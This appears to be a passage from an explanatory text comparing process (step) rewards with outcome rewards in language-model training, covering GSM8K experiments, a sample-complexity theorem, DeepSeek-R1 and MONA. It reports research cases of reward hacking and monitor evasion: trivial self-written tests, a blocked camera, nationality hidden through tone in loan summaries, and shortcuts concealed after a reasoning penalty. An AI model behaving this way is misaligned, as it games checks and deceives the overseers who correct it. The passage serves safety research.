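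Measuring accuracy alone misses some forms of surface process. The 39-step solution was correct, and an answer given from memory after three ignored searches can be correct too. To detect such cases, a developer can track the number of steps and tokens per correct answer, and replace the tool results in a sample of rollouts to see whether the answers change. The rewording test from *Reward Under Attack* also helps. If the score drops sharply after a faithful rewording, this indicates that the policy has learned to produce wording the grader rewards.

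The grader's accuracy also needs checking as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model of the same size as the policy to predict how well critiques would match human ones, so that they would not need a human critique for every example. Its accuracy gradually fell when they trained it only once, before reinforcement learning, but stayed high when they kept updating it on the policy's new critiques. The policy benefited modestly, with average benchmark scores rising from 54.9% to 55.5% for one model and from 62.7% to 63.6% for another. Updating the reward model too aggressively gave the first model an average of 54.1%, which was worse than not updating it.

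## Whether rewarding steps beats rewarding answers alone

Rewarding steps gives the policy another grader to exploit and usually takes extra labels or compute. It is worth doing only if it makes final answers more accurate, the reasoning behind them sounder, or training more efficient. An experiment can show one of these benefits without the others.

### The first direct comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured both the accuracy of models' answers and the soundness of their reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. They estimated reasoning error from human ratings of 200 solutions per model.

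The 70-billion-parameter model started either from a prompt with five worked examples or from SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions. Uesato's team counted SFT as process feedback because it supervises every line. In reinforcement learning, the model then wrote many solutions and trained on a selection of them, for up to five rounds. There were three ways to select:

- keep solutions with the right final answer;
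- keep whichever of 96 solutions an ORM scored highest;
- build a solution step by step, with a PRM choosing the best of 96 candidates for each step.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted with reward-model scores.

| Training | Vote | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
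| SFT | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompt, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| SFT, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, SFT and training on final answers led to nearly the same final-answer error. Final answers require much less annotation, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a full solution. But the model trained on final answers made nearly twice as many reasoning errors as the SFT model. In one solution, it stated that there are two days in a day but still found the right number of face masks for two days. The measurements of reasoning error are noisy, though. The SFT model's rate is 18.0% if only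 one rater had to see a mistake and 4.8% if both did.

Reasoning errors fell sharply when a reward model chose among the solutions, even if it was an outcome reward model (ORM), trained only on outcomes. The ORM's scores for single steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. An ORM can learn to recognise sound steps because those in failed solutions also appear in many successful ones. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on ORM scores therefore rewarded sound steps without using step labels.

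The three models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning come closest to testing step rewards alone. Among them, the PRM gave no advantage over the ORM on either measure. When each model wrote one solution, the final-answer error was 35.0% after training on final answers, 31.2% with the ORM and 34.4% with the PRM. The PRM was at a disadvantage because its step labels covered only 1,560 solutions. The study is good evidence that a reward model that checks steps helps to select sound solutions, but weaker evidence that people must label the steps or that reinforcement learning must reward them.

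Sounder reasoning may also make it easier to tell when an answer is wrong. When the SFT model with PRM selection declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the PRM was least confident, its error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error of the prompted model trained on final answers fell about threefold.

Mathematics is probably a favourable case for outcome rewards. False steps usually lead to false answers there, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome rewards to differ more in tasks where bad behaviour improves the measured outcome, such as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

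### What a theorem says about the data required

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, in one setting, step labels do not exponentially reduce the number of examples a policy needs to learn. In their model, every step has a true reward. Process data records each of these rewards, while outcome data records only their sum. Their method fits step scores that add up to the observed totals, then treats those scores as observed rewards.

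With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in estimating how well a policy will do is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. The important quantity is the coverage coefficient $C$. For every situation and action, take the probability that the new policy ends up there and divide it by the probability under the policy that collected the data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

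Suppose a task has 30 stages, and at each stage the agent picks one of two tools. The situation is just the stage number. The data comes from an agent that picks at random, and the new policy always picks the first tool. At each stage, the new policy picks the first tool with probability 1 and the old agent picks it with probability 1/2, so $C$ is 2. For whole trajectories the ratio is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, because the old agent has only a 1 in $2^{30}$ chance of picking the first tool 30 times in a row. The theorem shows that coverage of single choices is enough to learn from totals, although coverage of whole trajectories had seemed necessary.

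This works because the data contains many combinations of choices. If trajectories that use the first tool at stage 7 have totals 0.02 higher on average than the others, that difference is the value of the choice. If the old agent never used the first tool at stage 7, $C$ is infinite, and we could not estimate the value of that choice from step rewards either.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between rewarding steps and rewarding answers alone probably comes from the algorithms. That conclusion is too strong for language models.

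- The theorem ignores factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Against one known algorithm for process data, their guarantee for outcome data is worse by a factor of $H^3$, which is 27,000 for 30 steps. The real difference may be much smaller.
- In text, the situation is everything written so far, so it never recurs by another route. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single choices then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. $C$ is a billion again, and the guarantee is useless for either kind of feedback.
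- If only the answer to the pencil problem earns a reward, the true step rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and revealing them adds nothing. A human label saying that "5 × 4 = 20" is correct is extra information, which the theorem does not count.
- The data is fixed in advance and the rewards contain no errors. The result does not cover a policy that must first find a success by exploring, nor the compute that training takes, nor mistakes by a PRM.

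Counting trajectories also leaves out how much labelling each one needs. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a compliance assistant reasons through 12 legal steps, so process supervision needs 12 labels for each case, while outcome supervision needs one verdict.

### Why the advantage is safer than the Q value

Jia and colleagues also studied step scores estimated from rollouts. They showed that any policy's advantage function is a sound process reward, because the policy that maximises it also performs best on the real task. Maximising Q values, the chances of success after each step, can instead produce a worse policy.

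Their two-step counterexample can be described as an agent choosing method B or method C and then working carefully or hastily. Method B always succeeds with care and always fails with haste. Method C succeeds two-thirds of the time with care and half the time with haste. The policy that supplies the scores picks B and always works hastily, so B has a Q value of 0 and C has a Q value of 0.5.

| Choices | Real chance of success | Sum of Q values | Sum of advantages |
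|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1.00 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| B, hasty | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 0.67 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| C, hasty | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |

Summing Q values makes C with care look best, because the sum counts C's prospects twice. Summed advantages telescope, as in potential-based shaping, to the real chance of success minus that of the scoring policy, which is 0 here. The soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* are estimates of Q values, so summing them risks the same error. This risk does not apply to methods that take the minimum or use only the last score. The result for advantages guarantees only that they are safe to optimise, not that they speed up learning.

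### Two negative results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known decision against step rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in that project, with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic. A program rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used no learned outcome or process reward model for reasoning because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team had tried PRMs early in the project and given up on them. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. For example, in one R1-Zero solution, the model squares an equation, continues, then writes "Wait"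 and restarts the derivation. A PRM that stops at the first error would give the recovery no credit.

These objections apply to learned graders. DeepSeek did add one simple process reward that a program can compute: the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. It lowered performance slightly, but the team kept it because people found the result easier to read.

The other negative result covers more kinds of step reward. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two sets of synthetic puzzles. In one set, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons between dishes. Half of these puzzles lack a necessary comparison, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other set, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list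 of if-then rules.

The team divided solutions into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags. It took step scores from a language-model judge, from a program that matched intermediate values, and from entropy. It also tried applying the step scores to the reasoning and the outcome reward to the answer, and tried weighted mixtures of the two. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any model on either set. The paper reports no figures for these runs, so readers cannot tell how close any of them came.

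Ordinary GRPO failed on the price puzzles too. All three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles. Before training, the three-billion-parameter model solved 0.7% of the answerable puzzles and 18.9% of the unanswerable ones. With five rollouts per puzzle, about 3% of the groups for answerable puzzles would contain a right answer to reinforce, compared with 65% for unanswerable ones, which suggests why the models learned to answer "Unknown". A step reward would have had to overcome a strong push towards that answer.

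Two other changes did help. When the team added a correct solution to every group of rollouts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% and the three-billion-parameter model reached 65.7%. Starting training on easier puzzles brought these two models to 97.1% and 94.1%, respectively, but left the smallest model at 50%.

### When step rewards help

Long solutions alone do not make step rewards necessary. R1-Zero learned only from answer rewards while writing up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. But it had 16 attempts per question and about 5.3 million rollouts, enough to average out much of the error in crediting individual steps. An agent that makes a hundred tool calls per attempt cannot train on that many rollouts, so it has more to gain from step rewards.

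The share of failed rollouts matters more. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 rollouts would have a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer if all problems were equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share is lower, but outcome rewards clearly still provided a training signal. Step rewards can help most when nearly every group has no right answers. DM-PRM's large gains over GRPO came from tasks of that kind.

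The models also failed most of the price puzzles, but step rewards did not help there. A program could compare each price with the true value, so uncheckable steps were not the problem. The puzzles offered a shortcut that worked half the time, which may explain the result. The small models may also have written too few correct steps to reinforce. Liu, Dhole and colleagues tested neither explanation, so both are guesses.

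The results of controlled comparisons from 2026 also depend on what was measured. In *PRO-Step*, the PRM's verdicts added little accuracy to a search that already used final answers. In Lee's clinical task, the call reward improved the calls but not the classifications. This resembles Uesato's first two results, where process feedback improved the reasoning steps far more than the answers.

The evidence on efficiency is also mixed. In *Rewarding Progress*, training with step rewards needed far fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model (ORM), but the verifiers that supplied those rewards took many rollouts of their own to train.

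### The safety case for approving steps

Some researchers want to supervise steps even if this does not improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced Lightman's results, raised the hope of a method "both more performant and more aligned", but noted that nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics.

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, had made the fuller argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). The paper defines a process-based system as one that divides a task into parts people can understand, with the reasoning in each part supervised, and an outcome-based system as one trained end to end on final results. It gives two reasons to prefer process-based systems.

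The practical reason to reward steps is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. Nobody can wait 30 years to reward a good forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects, but a supervisor can check whether a literature review found the relevant trials, excluded the badly biased ones and drew a conclusion that the remaining trials support.

The other reason is safety. Every outcome measure is a proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Training an AI business adviser on profits, for example, reinforces whatever raises reported profits. If the adviser is instead trained on a supervisor's judgement of each proposal before it is carried out, a scheme the supervisor would reject gets no reward, however profitable it would have been.

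A reader of Ought's post objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome. The objection is persuasive for software, where people can often write better tests, but much less so for a 30-year forecast.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. (The commentary *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the same proposal.) Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with every later reward, while MONA credits it only with its own reward and an overseer's approval:

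$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead. But the overseer gives it without observing what the action leads to. If an early action sets up a later trick that the overseer has not foreseen, the reward from the trick does not reinforce the action.

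The team compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards:

| Task | What ordinary training learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, then code that passes only those | More useful tests and code that did better on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary | To decide without it |
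| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid world. In the loan task, the most revealing of the three, the team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. It had learned to describe identical finances in a more doubtful tone when the applicant was English rather than Welsh. Swapping only the nationality changed this model's decisions, but not those of the model trained with MONA.

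Most of the step-reward methods described so far lack this protection. Process-supervised GRPO adds all later step scores to a step's advantage, so an early step still gains from a later trick. A shared outcome reward has the same effect. Step scores from rollouts are also unsuitable. When Farquhar's team based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone and again hid the nationality in the summary.

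### Written steps may not produce the answer

One objection to rewarding steps is that the supervisor judges only the written reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge need not represent the model's internal reasoning. A low reasoning error shows that the written solution is sound, which is what a student needs, but not that the model reached its answer that way.

The loan summaries show how large the difference can be, since each sentence looked acceptable but the text still carried the forbidden information. Grading the text more strictly may only lead the model to hide more. In the small training run described earlier, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned after a penalty was applied to its written reasoning.

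MONA partly avoids the problem without anyone having to spot the hidden message. The step that writes the summary gets no credit for a later decision, so putting a code in the summary brings no reward. But this protects only what passes from one step to the next. If the model read the application and decided in a single step, nationality could affect the decision inside the network, and the overseer would see only a plausible explanation. In the programming task, an agent could still copy the expected test outputs into its code in one step. MONA also leaves an incentive to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

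Smaller steps reduce this risk. Actions are also easier to supervise than explanations, because someone who approves a tool call can judge what it will do regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

### Approval limits performance

The other objection is that an overseer cannot approve a good idea without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would probably not learn such a move. Ought also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that this is how it displaced more structured systems in vision and language.

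DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's results show that a model can learn to reason well without rewards for each step when a program can reliably check its answers.

How much training on approval hurts performance therefore depends on how good the outcome measure is. In the programming task, the model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, because the measured reward did not accurately reflect program quality. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, the same restriction would have made the player weaker without any benefit.

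The overseer can also accept more risk in return for performance. Under the most cautious option in *MONA*, the overseer approves an action only if it fits a plan that the overseer could carry out personally. Under a looser option, the overseer approves actions that look useful, which allows plans that the overseer can recognise as good but could not have devised. The overseer can also consult a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick.

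Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all.
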